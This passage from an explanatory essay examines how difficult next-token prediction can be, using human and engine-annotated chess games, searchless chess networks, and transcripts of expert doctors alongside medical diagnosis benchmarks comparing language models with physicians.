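A predictor has to predict the moves the players made, although the header may suggest that it has to find winning moves. The best model of those players therefore gets the lowest loss, even if another predictor is better at chess. Suppose that players at some rating find the best move in a position 30% of the time, make a tempting mistake 50% of the time and play a third move 20% of the time. A predictor that gives exactly these odds has an average loss of 1.49 bits. A predictor that knows the best move, and puts 90% on it and 5% on each of the others, has an average loss of 3.07 bits.

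The same thing happens with real models. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a network trained to predict human moves. Letting it search through possible continuations, which is how chess programs become strong, made its predictions worse. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that traditional chess engines predict human moves less accurately than models trained to predict them.

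*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested Maia-3, the best published model of human play, on 884,049 Lichess positions and reports that its first choice matched the human move only 57.1% of the time. On the same test, GPT-3.5, a general language model that OpenAI had not built for chess, scored 53.7%, above Maia-2's 52.0%. GPT-3.5 had evidently learned a good deal about how people play from predicting ordinary text.

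The stronger the players, the more predicting a move resembles finding a good one. *UniMaia* (2026) finds that higher-rated players' moves are easier to predict because they play more consistently. When Zhang, Jacob and colleagues let Allie search ahead, it became better at predicting players rated 2300 and above. Predicting strong players requires some of the same calculation they do. But a person found each of these moves, often within seconds. A master with the same record and ample time could usually find it too, so the strong moves in such games don't require deep calculation.

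### Playing better than every player in the data

A model that predicts weak players' moves can still play better than they do. Zhang and colleagues showed this with three small transformers trained on Lichess games from January to October 2023. The games came from players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The text contained the moves and then the result, without ratings. The models processed it one character at a time and had no access to a board or the rules.

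Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three weakened levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The temperature setting controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. With the temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper also gives a figure of about 1450 for the 1000 model. The 1500 model did not surpass its players.

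At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the program plays a move 30% of the time if the model gives it a 30% probability. Lower temperatures favour the more likely moves. Zhang and colleagues used temperatures as low as 0.001, where the program almost always plays the most likely move.

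They prove that plain sampling, at a temperature of 1, cannot beat the best player in their setting. The proof assumes that each of k players is equally likely to be the one choosing the move in any position, and that the model learns the resulting mixture perfectly. Sampling from the model is then the same as picking a player at random for each move. The model's average reward R is the mean of the players' average rewards:

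R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest Rᵢ

A mean can't exceed the largest number averaged. The result might not hold if the better players appeared more often in the positions they handle well, a case that Zhang and colleagues leave open.

Lowering the temperature can get past this limit because it works like a majority vote. Suppose two players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time, but otherwise make different mistakes.

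| Who chooses | Best move | Mistake A | Mistake B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Model, temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Model, temperature 0.5 | 47% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Model, temperature 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Model, temperature near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each player prefers a different mistake, so the best move has the highest average probability. If both preferred mistake A, the model would give it 60%, and at a temperature near zero it would play that mistake every time, so voting would make play worse. Abreu and colleagues also state that this kind of improvement requires uncorrelated errors.

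Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats the best player at every low enough temperature if and only if it would beat that player by always playing its most likely move. This can happen even if all the data come from one player. If that player usually plays the best move but sometimes picks a legal move at random, the best move is still the most likely one in every position. It can also happen with specialists. Suppose one player is perfect in openings and random in endgames, and another is the reverse. In an endgame with 20 legal moves, averaging their move probabilities gives 52.5% for the best move and 2.5% for each of the others, so a model that always plays its most likely move is perfect in both phases.

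In real games, most of the improvement came from a few positions. This fits the idea that voting removes blunders, since weak players often play reasonably until one bad mistake decides the game. The researchers took 100 games by the 1000 model and used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each move it might make. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.8% to 40.0%, and in some positions the gain was over 5 percentage points. The model's moves also matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

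Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its data were less diverse. They propose that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 with random errors added, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. To check this, they measured how varied the players' choices were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The choices were most varied in the data for the 1000 model, less varied for the 1300 model and least varied for the 1500 model. But most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measurement covers mainly openings and some endgames. Varied choices also don't show that the players' mistakes are independent, and with only three models the explanation remains a hypothesis.

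Work on much stronger players fits it loosely. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) combines models that each imitate one grandmaster. It played best with two models active at a time and got weaker with more. It also beat versions whose models were trained on random mixtures of the same games, so the advantage came from specialization rather than from combining many models.

The transcendence result is a clear case of error-averaging. Many people play far better than a 1500 rating. Zhang and colleagues warn that the effect "does not offer any evidence for a model being able to produce novel solutions" beyond a human expert's. Next-token prediction also doesn't reward leaving out the players' mistakes. A predictor that put all its probability on the best move in the table above would have an infinite loss whenever a player made a mistake. Training rewards accurate odds for mistakes too, so people have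 to lower the temperature afterwards to remove them.

### The final board before the moves

A game has at most three possible results, but a drawing of the final board could show far more positions. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on Lichess games written in two orders, with the moves either before or after a description of the final board.

To work out the final board from the moves, a program only has to play them in order. Working backwards is harder, and different games can end in the same position. In the short game above, White could have brought out the queen on move 2 and the bishop on move 3 and reached the same final board. A predictor that starts with the board therefore has to judge which of many possible games people would have played.

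The board-first models had a higher loss but also a higher estimated epiplexity, the measure of how much structure a model learns. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the models with little compute. They suggest that models trained with so little compute learn only surface patterns that both versions share.

Finzi and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on two other tasks. Both kinds did about equally well on chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move, but the board-first models were clearly more accurate at estimating which side stands better and by how much. Predicting in the harder direction had apparently taught them more about positions, though this didn't help them choose moves.

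The experiment shows that a higher loss can go with more learning. Someone who compared only the losses would have picked the moves-first version as the better training text and ended up with the model that was worse at judging positions. The result is not evidence of a superhuman demand, because nobody has shown that inferring a game from its final board is infeasible in the way that inverting a hash appears to be, and some chess problems require people to do this.

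### Asking for a stronger player than any in the data

If a model has learned to use the ratings in a game's header, a user could enter 3500 and hope for better chess than any person has played. No human game in the training data has such a rating, so the loss never measured the model's predictions after a header like that.

A model learns to use a header only if the header helps it predict something in training, and some models barely use the rating. *ChessGPT* (2023) reports that changing the requested rating made little difference to the quality of the moves, and suggests that the model had learned one average style of play. Models can learn to follow other kinds of request. Badanin trained CHSM8 on games paired with plain-English descriptions of each side's style, and asking it to castle queenside raised the share of games in which it did so from 13% to 94%.

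Other models do use the rating. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2 in positions where it blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. It chose the best move 14.4% of the time in the lowest band, below 1200, and 89.4% of the time between 1800 and 1999. Yet at every setting, simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from its internal states with about 96% accuracy. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, Maia-2 chose the best move 82.8% of the time in the lowest band.

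So the model still had knowledge that it didn't use when imitating a weak player, much as a model continuing a beginner's homework may be able to give the right answer. Jiao and colleagues retrained the layer on moves that Maia-2 already found at its highest setting, "2000 and above". They recovered that setting's strength at lower settings, but did not test whether the model could play better than that.

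Maia-3 accepts any rating from 0 to 5000. According to Monroe and colleagues, it learns one list of numbers for a rating of 0 and another for 5000, and mixes them in proportion, so a rating of 4000 uses 20% of the first and 80% of the second. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the rating from 700 to 2500. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, the relevant computation moved an average of about 0.9 layers deeper into the eight-layer network. The rating therefore changes how the network arrives at a move. But Litman tested only ratings within the human range, and accepting a rating of 4000 doesn't ensure that the network plays at that level.

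A model can play below a rating even when that rating is in its training data. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues set the chess model Allie to 2500 and had it always play its top-ranked move. Against people rated about 2500, it performed at only 2260. When they matched the rating to the opponent and had Allie search further in positions where it predicted a person would think longer, its performance rose to 2528. The search used only predictions learned from human games. Copying strong players' moves without their calculation was not enough, and extra computation during play made up the difference.

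Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, have tried the same idea in other games and in simulated robots. They put the return, the total reward still to come, before each action in the training data, then ask the trained model for a high return. *Decision Transformer* (2021) reports that the model usually achieved higher returns when the researchers requested higher ones. In some Atari games, such as Seaquest, it could follow requests for returns higher than any in the data. Zhang and colleagues describe this as another possible and promising route to transcendence.

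Later work gives reasons not to expect it in general. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) constructs a two-step case in which every recorded attempt earns 1, though the right combination of steps would earn 2. The model has no example to follow when the requested return is 2. The proof assumes that it then follows the attempts that earned 1. Both first steps are equally common in those attempts, so it chooses between them at random. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes the difficulty as a conflict between requesting a high return and requesting one that appears in the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still classes the method as a form of imitation, limited by what its dataset covers and by how well the model can combine the parts.

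Chance creates another problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a request for a high return favours actions with a good chance of an exceptional outcome, which may not be the best actions on average. Chess has no dice, but the opponent's reply is similarly uncertain. A trap might win 55% of games and lose the rest, while a solid move wins 50%, draws 30% and loses 20%. The solid move scores 65% on average and the trap 55%, but a header recording a White win favours the trap. White's queen move in the short game above is this kind of gamble, because an attentive opponent would defend the pawn.

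If a language model is trained on the open web, its data may include players rated 3500, because people publish games between chess engines, whose ratings reach that level. A model asked to play at that rating would then be imitating an engine rather than extrapolating from human games.

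## A chess game annotated by a computer engine

People also publish games that an engine such as Stockfish has already analysed, with a score for each position. Lichess offers the records of 7.95 billion standard games for download, and about 6% of them, or nearly 480 million, contain Stockfish's scores. This is part of a sample game from the site, slightly simplified:

```
10... Qc7 {-0.12}   11. Nbd2 {-3.15}   11... h6 {-2.99}
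12. Bh4 {-3.0}      12... Ba6 {-0.12}  13. b3 {-4.14}
```

The number after each move is White's advantage in pawns, so a negative number means that Black is ahead. White's knight move on move 11 took the game from level to a Black lead equivalent to three pawns. Black's bishop move on move 12 lost that advantage, and White's reply gave it back. The players, rated 2100 and 2000, couldn't have supplied these numbers. A predictor that reads the record from the start has to assign a probability to −3.15 before it appears.

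No person can judge positions as well as the program that produced the scores. An engine first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and engines have become much stronger since. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a rating of 3652 for Stockfish on a list from April 2026, though that list rates engines by their games against each other, so its ratings aren't directly comparable to human ones.

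Playing perfect chess would not be enough to predict the scores exactly, because they also depend on the version of the program and how long it ran, which the record of a game doesn't show. Lichess has a separate file of 395 million evaluated positions. For one position, it includes three analyses that scored the same bishop move at 3.11, 2.92 and 1.86 pawns.

### Endgame tables

When only a few pieces are left, a computer can calculate how the game will end if both sides play perfectly. An endgame table lists every possible position with a given set of pieces, along with whether the side to move wins, loses or draws. Some tables also give the distance to mate, which is the number of moves to checkmate under perfect play. For example, a line might read "White king g6, White rook a1, Black king g8, White to move, mate in 1."

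A program builds such a table backwards:

1. It marks every checkmate.
2. It marks a position as won if the side to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and records the shortest way to do so.
3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and records the longest defence.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The positions left over are draws.

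With a king and rook against a king, the longest win takes 16 moves. Complete tables now exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and some of the wins in them take more than 500 moves. The number of moves to a win depends only on the rules of chess, so the context fully determines it. The largest tables cover more than 400 trillion positions, too many for memorization to help much.

### DeepMind's chess without search

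Engines get their scores by searching, but a network can try to predict the scores without examining any later moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They took 10 million Lichess games, removed duplicate positions and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each of the remaining 530 million positions. This gave them 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They converted each score into a chance of winning:

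win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × c))

where c is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn. By this formula, the knight move in the sample game cut White's chances from 49% to 24%.

The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bands and trained transformers to predict the band from a position and a move. This is very close to next-token prediction with a vocabulary of 128 tokens, where guessing uniformly gives a loss of 7 bits. Training gave the main models some credit for neighbouring bands, but a small model trained on ordinary log loss did almost as well.

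To play a game, the program predicts the band for every legal move and chooses the move with the best expected result. The table compares three sizes of network with the version of Stockfish that labelled the data. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs.

| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
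| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The networks could not have done this from memory, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The largest network was still rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, Stockfish, so it should score about 9% in games against it. A stronger teacher probably wouldn't have helped much. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long per move, a small network trained on the new scores solved about as many puzzles as before.

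The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while bots play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that bots punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When the network's top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish and could let Stockfish choose, because otherwise it sometimes played aimlessly in won positions without finishing the game.

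The networks learned much more from the scores than they would have from the best moves alone. With the same number of training examples, a small network trained to predict scores was about 250 rating points stronger than one trained to predict Stockfish's chosen move.

### Progress since then

The strongest networks that play without search now learn from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that improves by playing against itself. In May 2026 Monroe and colleagues reported that a 191-million-parameter network, trained on games that Leela had played with search, was rated 2466 on a scale where DeepMind's largest network is rated 2299. If ratings from the two tournaments are comparable, the new network closes about two fifths of the gap between DeepMind's network and the engine that DeepMind's network learned from. The new network also needed about a third as much computation per move.

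Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve a network of this kind by having it play itself without search. The network then solved 94.9% of a large set of puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength rose slightly at best. The researchers avoid calling such networks grandmasters because nobody has tested one at the slow time controls of serious tournaments.

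Language models can also learn to write the scores. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on text that lists moves with their Stockfish scores. It reached grandmaster level when a search program used its predictions to explore about a hundred to a thousand moves per decision. Badanin describes a much smaller model, ChessLFM, which predicts its chance of winning before each move and plays at a rating of about 2000 with a shallow search.

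In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to a network from the chess engine Leela. The combined model, Queen, outputs a move with an explanation in English that ends with an evaluation, such as "Decisively winning for black by approximately 5.22 pawns". Its estimated rating is 2697, close to the median grandmaster's blitz rating of 2730 on Lichess. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201. Much of Queen's strength comes from the engine network, so its rating is poor evidence of what a language model could learn from annotated games alone.

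### Why a network can learn this in steps

A predictor can start by copying the previous score, because most moves barely change it. Next, it can learn to count material as beginners do, valuing a queen at nine pawns, a rook at five and a bishop or knight at three, which is enough to detect many blunders. Later it can learn that an exposed king is in danger and that a pawn close to promotion is worth more than other pawns, and eventually to recognize tactical tricks.

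Each of these steps lowers the loss. If a predictor's errors follow a bell curve, its average loss on a score given to a hundredth of a pawn is roughly

loss ≈ log₂(4.13 × typical error / 0.01)

where the typical error is the standard deviation in pawns. An error of two pawns costs 9.7 bits, one pawn 8.7 bits and half a pawn 7.7 bits. Halving the error always saves one bit, however the predictor does it. Gradient descent therefore has a slope to follow nearly all the way, whereas a half-learned method for inverting a hash saves nothing.

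The DeepMind experiments fit this account. Larger networks had a lower loss than smaller ones when they had enough games to learn from, and more games lowered the loss further. Even the network with 9 million parameters, a thirtieth the size of the largest, solved most of the puzzles.

The last steps toward matching an engine are much harder. The network that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved only 77% of their puzzles with a forced mate in four moves, and 81% after extra training. An engine can search longer when a position is complicated, but these networks do a fixed amount of computing for each evaluation. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether larger networks would close the remaining gap to Stockfish.

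Rough rules also help predict the entries in an endgame table. With a king and rook against a king, mate is usually closer when the lone king is near the edge of the board. But rules that sound sensible can fail in many positions. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network that an AI model built from its own rules for this ending. The network won from 62% of positions against one perfect defender, but it could force mate against every possible defence from only 8.7%. When the model replaced the rules with a table of exact distances, the network could force mate from every position. People routinely win this ending, so better rules certainly exist, but winning is easier than giving the exact number of moves to mate.

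### The machine among the authors

One objection is that a network predicting the scores is imitating Stockfish, the superhuman program that wrote them, so it doesn't have to be more capable than Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues say their method is unlikely to do much better than the engine that labels the data.

The objection is right that the engine, which wrote the annotated game together with the two players, could judge the positions. In this respect the example is weaker than the detective story or Brahe's journal, whose authors never solved the predictor's problem. But to predict Stockfish's scores, the predictor must match the engine's evaluations without seeing the search that produced them.

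As with human moves, the best predictor of Stockfish's annotations reproduces its mistakes too, so the loss doesn't reward judging positions much better than Stockfish does. Leela got past this kind of limit by training its network on the results of a search that the network guides. The search finds better moves than the network alone, so each round produces better training data than the last, while a fixed collection of annotated games stays the same.

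Whether the example shows depth depends on which tools the opposing specialist may use. A grandmaster with a library and ample time, but no computer, could not match the scores or fill in a seven-piece endgame table. Anyone with a laptop can install Stockfish and come very close to the floor. Predicting engine scores is therefore superhuman only compared with people working without machines, unlike finding the plaintext behind a hash.

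A chess game annotated by an engine is enough to refute one common form of the belief that predicting human text can't require more than human ability. A beginner can publish an annotated game with a few clicks, and the file may look like any other page that a person put online. The fact that a person published a text therefore doesn't limit how hard it is to predict. Someone who holds the belief could reply that it was only meant to cover words that people thought up themselves, and annotated games are no evidence against that narrower version.

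The same applies to other computer-calculated text, such as a programming tutorial that shows code and then its output, though the difficulty varies enormously. A loop that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 is easy to follow by hand, a weather simulation can take a supercomputer hours, and nobody can predict the output of a program that prints hashes of random strings it never shows. The difficulty also depends on whether the text includes the intermediate steps. Schultz and colleagues trained their model to write out a small search before choosing a move, listing positions, candidate moves and scores in order. Predicting each line of such a record from the earlier ones takes much less work than predicting the final choice without the record. An engine's score is hard to predict largely because the published game leaves out the millions of positions the engine examined to calculate it.

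## A transcript of an expert at work

A chess engine's score is hard to predict because the page leaves out the calculation behind it. An expert who thinks aloud puts much of the calculation on the page. Imagine a recording of a hospital doctor teaching a student:

> He's 45, and he's been breathless since he flew home on Monday. His left calf is swollen, so I'm worried about a clot in the lungs. Let's get a CT scan. Right, here it is. There's no clot, but these lymph nodes are far too big. I think it's lymphoma.

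Someone types this up and puts it online, and a model has to predict each sentence from the ones before it. To do this well, the model needs the doctor's knowledge and a good guess about what sort of doctor she is. Seeing the scan would also help, but it isn't in the transcript.

### Knowing what the doctor knows

To predict "a clot in the lungs", a model has to know that hours of sitting still can cause a clot in the leg, that the clot makes the calf swell, and that pieces of it can travel to the lungs. The doctor knew this, and her colleagues would too. She couldn't have said the sentence if it had needed an insight that no specialist has, so predicting it takes no more than expert knowledge. A model that also predicts transcripts of tax lawyers and lift engineers needs to know more fields, but still only at an expert's level.

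Knowing more medicine than the doctor wouldn't lower the loss on her words. She says "I think it's lymphoma", though a better diagnostician might already suspect sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that also enlarges the lymph nodes. The predictor that gave her actual words the highest probability has the lowest loss. As with chess moves, the best predictor of a person also predicts her mistakes, including slips of the tongue.

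Script concordance tests measure a distinct skill, agreeing with experts. A participant reads about a patient, considers a diagnosis or treatment, receives a new fact and judges how far it should change the plan. An answer usually earns more credit if more members of an expert panel chose it. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* describes a study in which models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek often did worse than senior residents (doctors in the later years of specialist training). The researchers attributed this to the models' overconfidence.

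### Guessing who is speaking

Another doctor might have ordered a blood test before the scan. Suppose that lung specialists order the scan at once in 80% of such cases and newly qualified doctors in 30%, and that each group accounts for half of the transcripts. A predictor that can't distinguish the groups does best when it assigns a probability of 55% to an immediate scan, which gives an average loss of 0.99 bits. Identifying the doctor's group would reduce that loss to 0.80 bits.

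The header of a chess game often lists the players' ratings, but a transcript seldom includes a measure of the doctor's skill, so the predictor has to judge it from her words. If she uses a term that specialists use four times as often as beginners, the chance that she is a specialist rises from 50% to 80%, and the predicted chance of the scan rises from 55% to 70%.

The doctor never has to make this guess, because she knows who she is. A predictor therefore needs a skill she doesn't need. People have this skill too, and an examiner, for example, can often tell a strong student from a weak one within minutes.

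Doctors can be bad at telling an expert's case discussion from an AI's imitation. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a system that imitates the experts who discuss difficult cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. Five physicians read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the human expert, and tried to say which was which. They were right in 16 of 62 trials, when guessing would have given about 31. They had apparently noticed a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One physician credited CaBot with "human speech patterns" and the human expert with "AI speech patterns".

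CaBot's success shows that a machine can imitate experts convincingly. Predicting the words a particular expert used is harder, just as predicting a real patient's ammonia level is harder than inventing a plausible one.

### What the doctor can see

The scan result is a hidden fact, like the ammonia level in the doctor's report, so even a medical genius couldn't be sure of it from the page. Doctors also use sounds and nonverbal cues that written records leave out, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026).

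The expert's words reveal some hidden facts. If the doctor says "oh dear" when she opens the scan, a predictor can raise the probability of bad news. A doctor who already knows the diagnosis may steer the discussion towards it. Buckley and colleagues excluded cases from the comparison with CaBot if the human expert had known the final diagnosis, helped treat the patient or used information missing from the written case.

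### When a biopsy result follows

Now suppose the page has one more line: "Biopsy: sarcoidosis. No lymphoma." The doctor didn't supply this result, and it contradicts her. To predict it, a model has to estimate what disease the patient has, whatever the doctor thinks, so the loss now rewards the model for being right where she was wrong.

Her opinion is still useful evidence. But a better diagnostician could tell which of her opinions were most likely to be wrong and would have a lower loss on the biopsy results, like the forecaster who could tell which bills were likely to pass. The same model should therefore predict that the doctor will say "lymphoma" and also give sarcoidosis a good chance of appearing in the biopsy report. A transcript of a mechanic giving his opinion about a noisy engine, then reporting what he found when he opened it, also requires predicting both the expert's opinion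 and the actual fault.

The NEJM has published texts like this since 1923. In its clinicopathologic conferences, an expert receives a written account of a real patient at Massachusetts General Hospital and reasons through the possible causes before an audience. The article then reports further tests and the final diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues collected 7,102 of these cases.

A model reading such an article from the start gets the expert's discussion before it has to predict the final diagnosis. Researchers who test models usually withhold the discussion, so the model has to work out the diagnosis without it.

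### Models and doctors on the same cases

Models have improved quickly on these cases. GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis first in 22% of 75 cases (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*). OpenAI's o1-preview did so in 52% of a different set of 143 cases, and included the correct diagnosis somewhere on its list in 78% (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*).

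Google tested its medical model AMIE against 20 clinicians on 302 published cases. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* reports that AMIE's ten best guesses included the right diagnosis in 59.1% of cases. The clinicians managed 33.6% unaided and 44.4% with search engines and standard medical references. According to NEJM Clinician, the clinicians saw the test results as well as the patient's history, while AMIE was given only the history.

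The widest gap comes from a Microsoft study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 NEJM cases into an interactive test. The player starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to a single diagnosis. A second language model, which has the whole case, reveals each finding only on request.

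Twenty-one doctors with a median of 12 years' experience tried the 56 most recent cases and were right 19.9% of the time. The best doctor scored 41%. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% on the full set. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests or challenging the leading theory. With o3 as that model, it scored 81.9%. It scored 85.5% when it combined several independent runs, so the extra 3.6 points may come from averaging out errors.

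None of these systems learned only from predicting text. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* explains that OpenAI's o1 models are reasoning models. Google optimized AMIE for diagnosis, and CaBot can search 1.6 million medical abstracts. In Microsoft's test, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 49.3%, far below o3 but above the best doctor. GPT-4o was also trained further as a chatbot, so its score can't show what text prediction achieves alone.

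### Who the doctors were and what they could look up

The doctors in Microsoft's test were all generalists. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and could not use references, because a search might have turned up the published answer. The cases came from every branch of medicine. Nori and colleagues attribute the models' lead to their combining a generalist's range with the knowledge of many specialists, which they consider unrealistic to expect of one doctor. In a hospital, a generalist would refer a suspected cancer to an oncologist.

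A later version of the study, published in Science in October 2026, added a comparison with doctors who could use books and the internet. MAI-DxO was 2.3 times as accurate as those doctors and 3.7 times as accurate as doctors without references, according to Anews' *Microsoft ai outperforms doctors in medical diagnosis study* (2026). Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives the system's accuracy as 83%, which would put the two groups of doctors at about 36% and 22%. References therefore helped the doctors considerably but closed less than a quarter of their gap with MAI-DxO. The doctors were still generalists, as International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes, so the comparison doesn't show how a specialist in the right field would have done.

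### Memory, tidy cases and long lists

The models' training data may have included some of the cases and their answers. To check this, Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its knowledge cutoff. It listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But judging from the percentages, only about 34 cases were new, too few to rule out a drop of 20 points. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that memorization is unlikely but that only a prospective study could settle the question.

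Other evidence is mixed. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a study in which GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones. MAI-DxO did about as well on Microsoft's 56 newest cases as on the older ones, and most of the newest cases appeared after the models' training cutoffs. Brodeur and colleagues also used six cases that had never been released, to prevent memorization. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for doctors with conventional references, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

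A published case is also easier to diagnose than a patient because someone has already decided which facts to include. A reader who sees that the lymph nodes were normal also learns that a doctor thought to check them. But when Buckley and colleagues removed normal findings, the accuracy of models' first guesses fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points. The selection of cases may matter more. Nori and colleagues note that none of the patients in their test was healthy, so they couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that wasn't there.

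Brodeur and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The full o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or a very close one.

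| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

A patient with a clot in the lungs was getting worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model suggested that the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, might be the cause. KIOS reports that the model was right. Given a transcript of the team's discussion followed by the final diagnosis, a predictor would have predicted the diagnosis better by disagreeing with the team.

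allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique that also appeared as a letter to Science, points out that the model's lead shrinks as information accumulates. By admission, o1 is ahead of the first physician by only two patients, though it still leads the second by 12 percentage points. A narrowing lead is what one would expect if the later tests go a long way towards settling the diagnosis, because skill then matters less.

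Another objection in the critique is that the scoring favours long lists. Brodeur and colleagues gave full credit for the right diagnosis anywhere on a list of any length. On 101 of the NEJM cases, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and in its top ten 81.2% of the time. The model beat an earlier group of physicians on both measures, so long lists don't explain its whole lead. But log loss depends on how a predictor divides its probability among the diseases on the list. In the cases that Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues studied, the human experts each named about 17 possible diagnoses. A predictor that divided its probability evenly among 17 diagnoses would lose 4.1 bits even when one of them was right.

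### Mostly breadth

Brodeur and colleagues' 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the published title omits "superhuman." Beating generalists on cases from across medicine doesn't show depth of expertise. The experts who speak at the NEJM conferences are a fairer test, since they know the field, get the same written case as the model, and have time to prepare. Buckley and colleagues describe CaBot's diagnostic accuracy as level with that of these experts.

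Models also tend to fail where people fail. Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, gave an older Anthropic model 20 multiple-choice cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, several times each. It was right about half the time, significantly more often than readers of the journal's website, but it did better on the cases that readers found easier. It was right every time on nine cases and wrong every time on ten, so taking a vote among its answers would barely have improved its score.

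The closest thing to a test of depth comes from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for patients whose illness doctors haven't identified despite extensive tests. Buckley and colleagues gave a version of CaBot built on GPT-5.4 the referral letters of 72 such patients, and it named the specific disease or gene for 64% of them. But for most of the 72, the network had only a leading hypothesis, so a match showed agreement with expert opinion rather than with a confirmed outcome. CaBot named the correct diagnosis for 13 of the 26 patients who were diagnosed through the network's full evaluation.

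Some of the letters already mentioned the right diagnosis. In a set of 26 cases where the letter didn't, CaBot named the disease or gene in eight. Even a few such successes would be impressive, because the doctors who wrote the letters had not found a diagnosis. But the network's specialists had reached the same answers, using fuller records or further evaluation. To show depth, CaBot would have to name confirmed diagnoses that specialists in rare diseases missed after studying the same letters with a library and ample time.

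A model could still learn more than the expert knows wherever a text records an outcome that the expert didn't supply. Thousands of published cases pair early symptoms with a confirmed disease, and together they may contain a warning sign that no specialist has noticed. A model could learn to detect it in steps, as it could with the motion of Mars. Finding the sign would lower the model's loss on the biopsy result, but not on the doctor's own words, because she doesn't know about the sign.

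## A proof or poem that took its author hours

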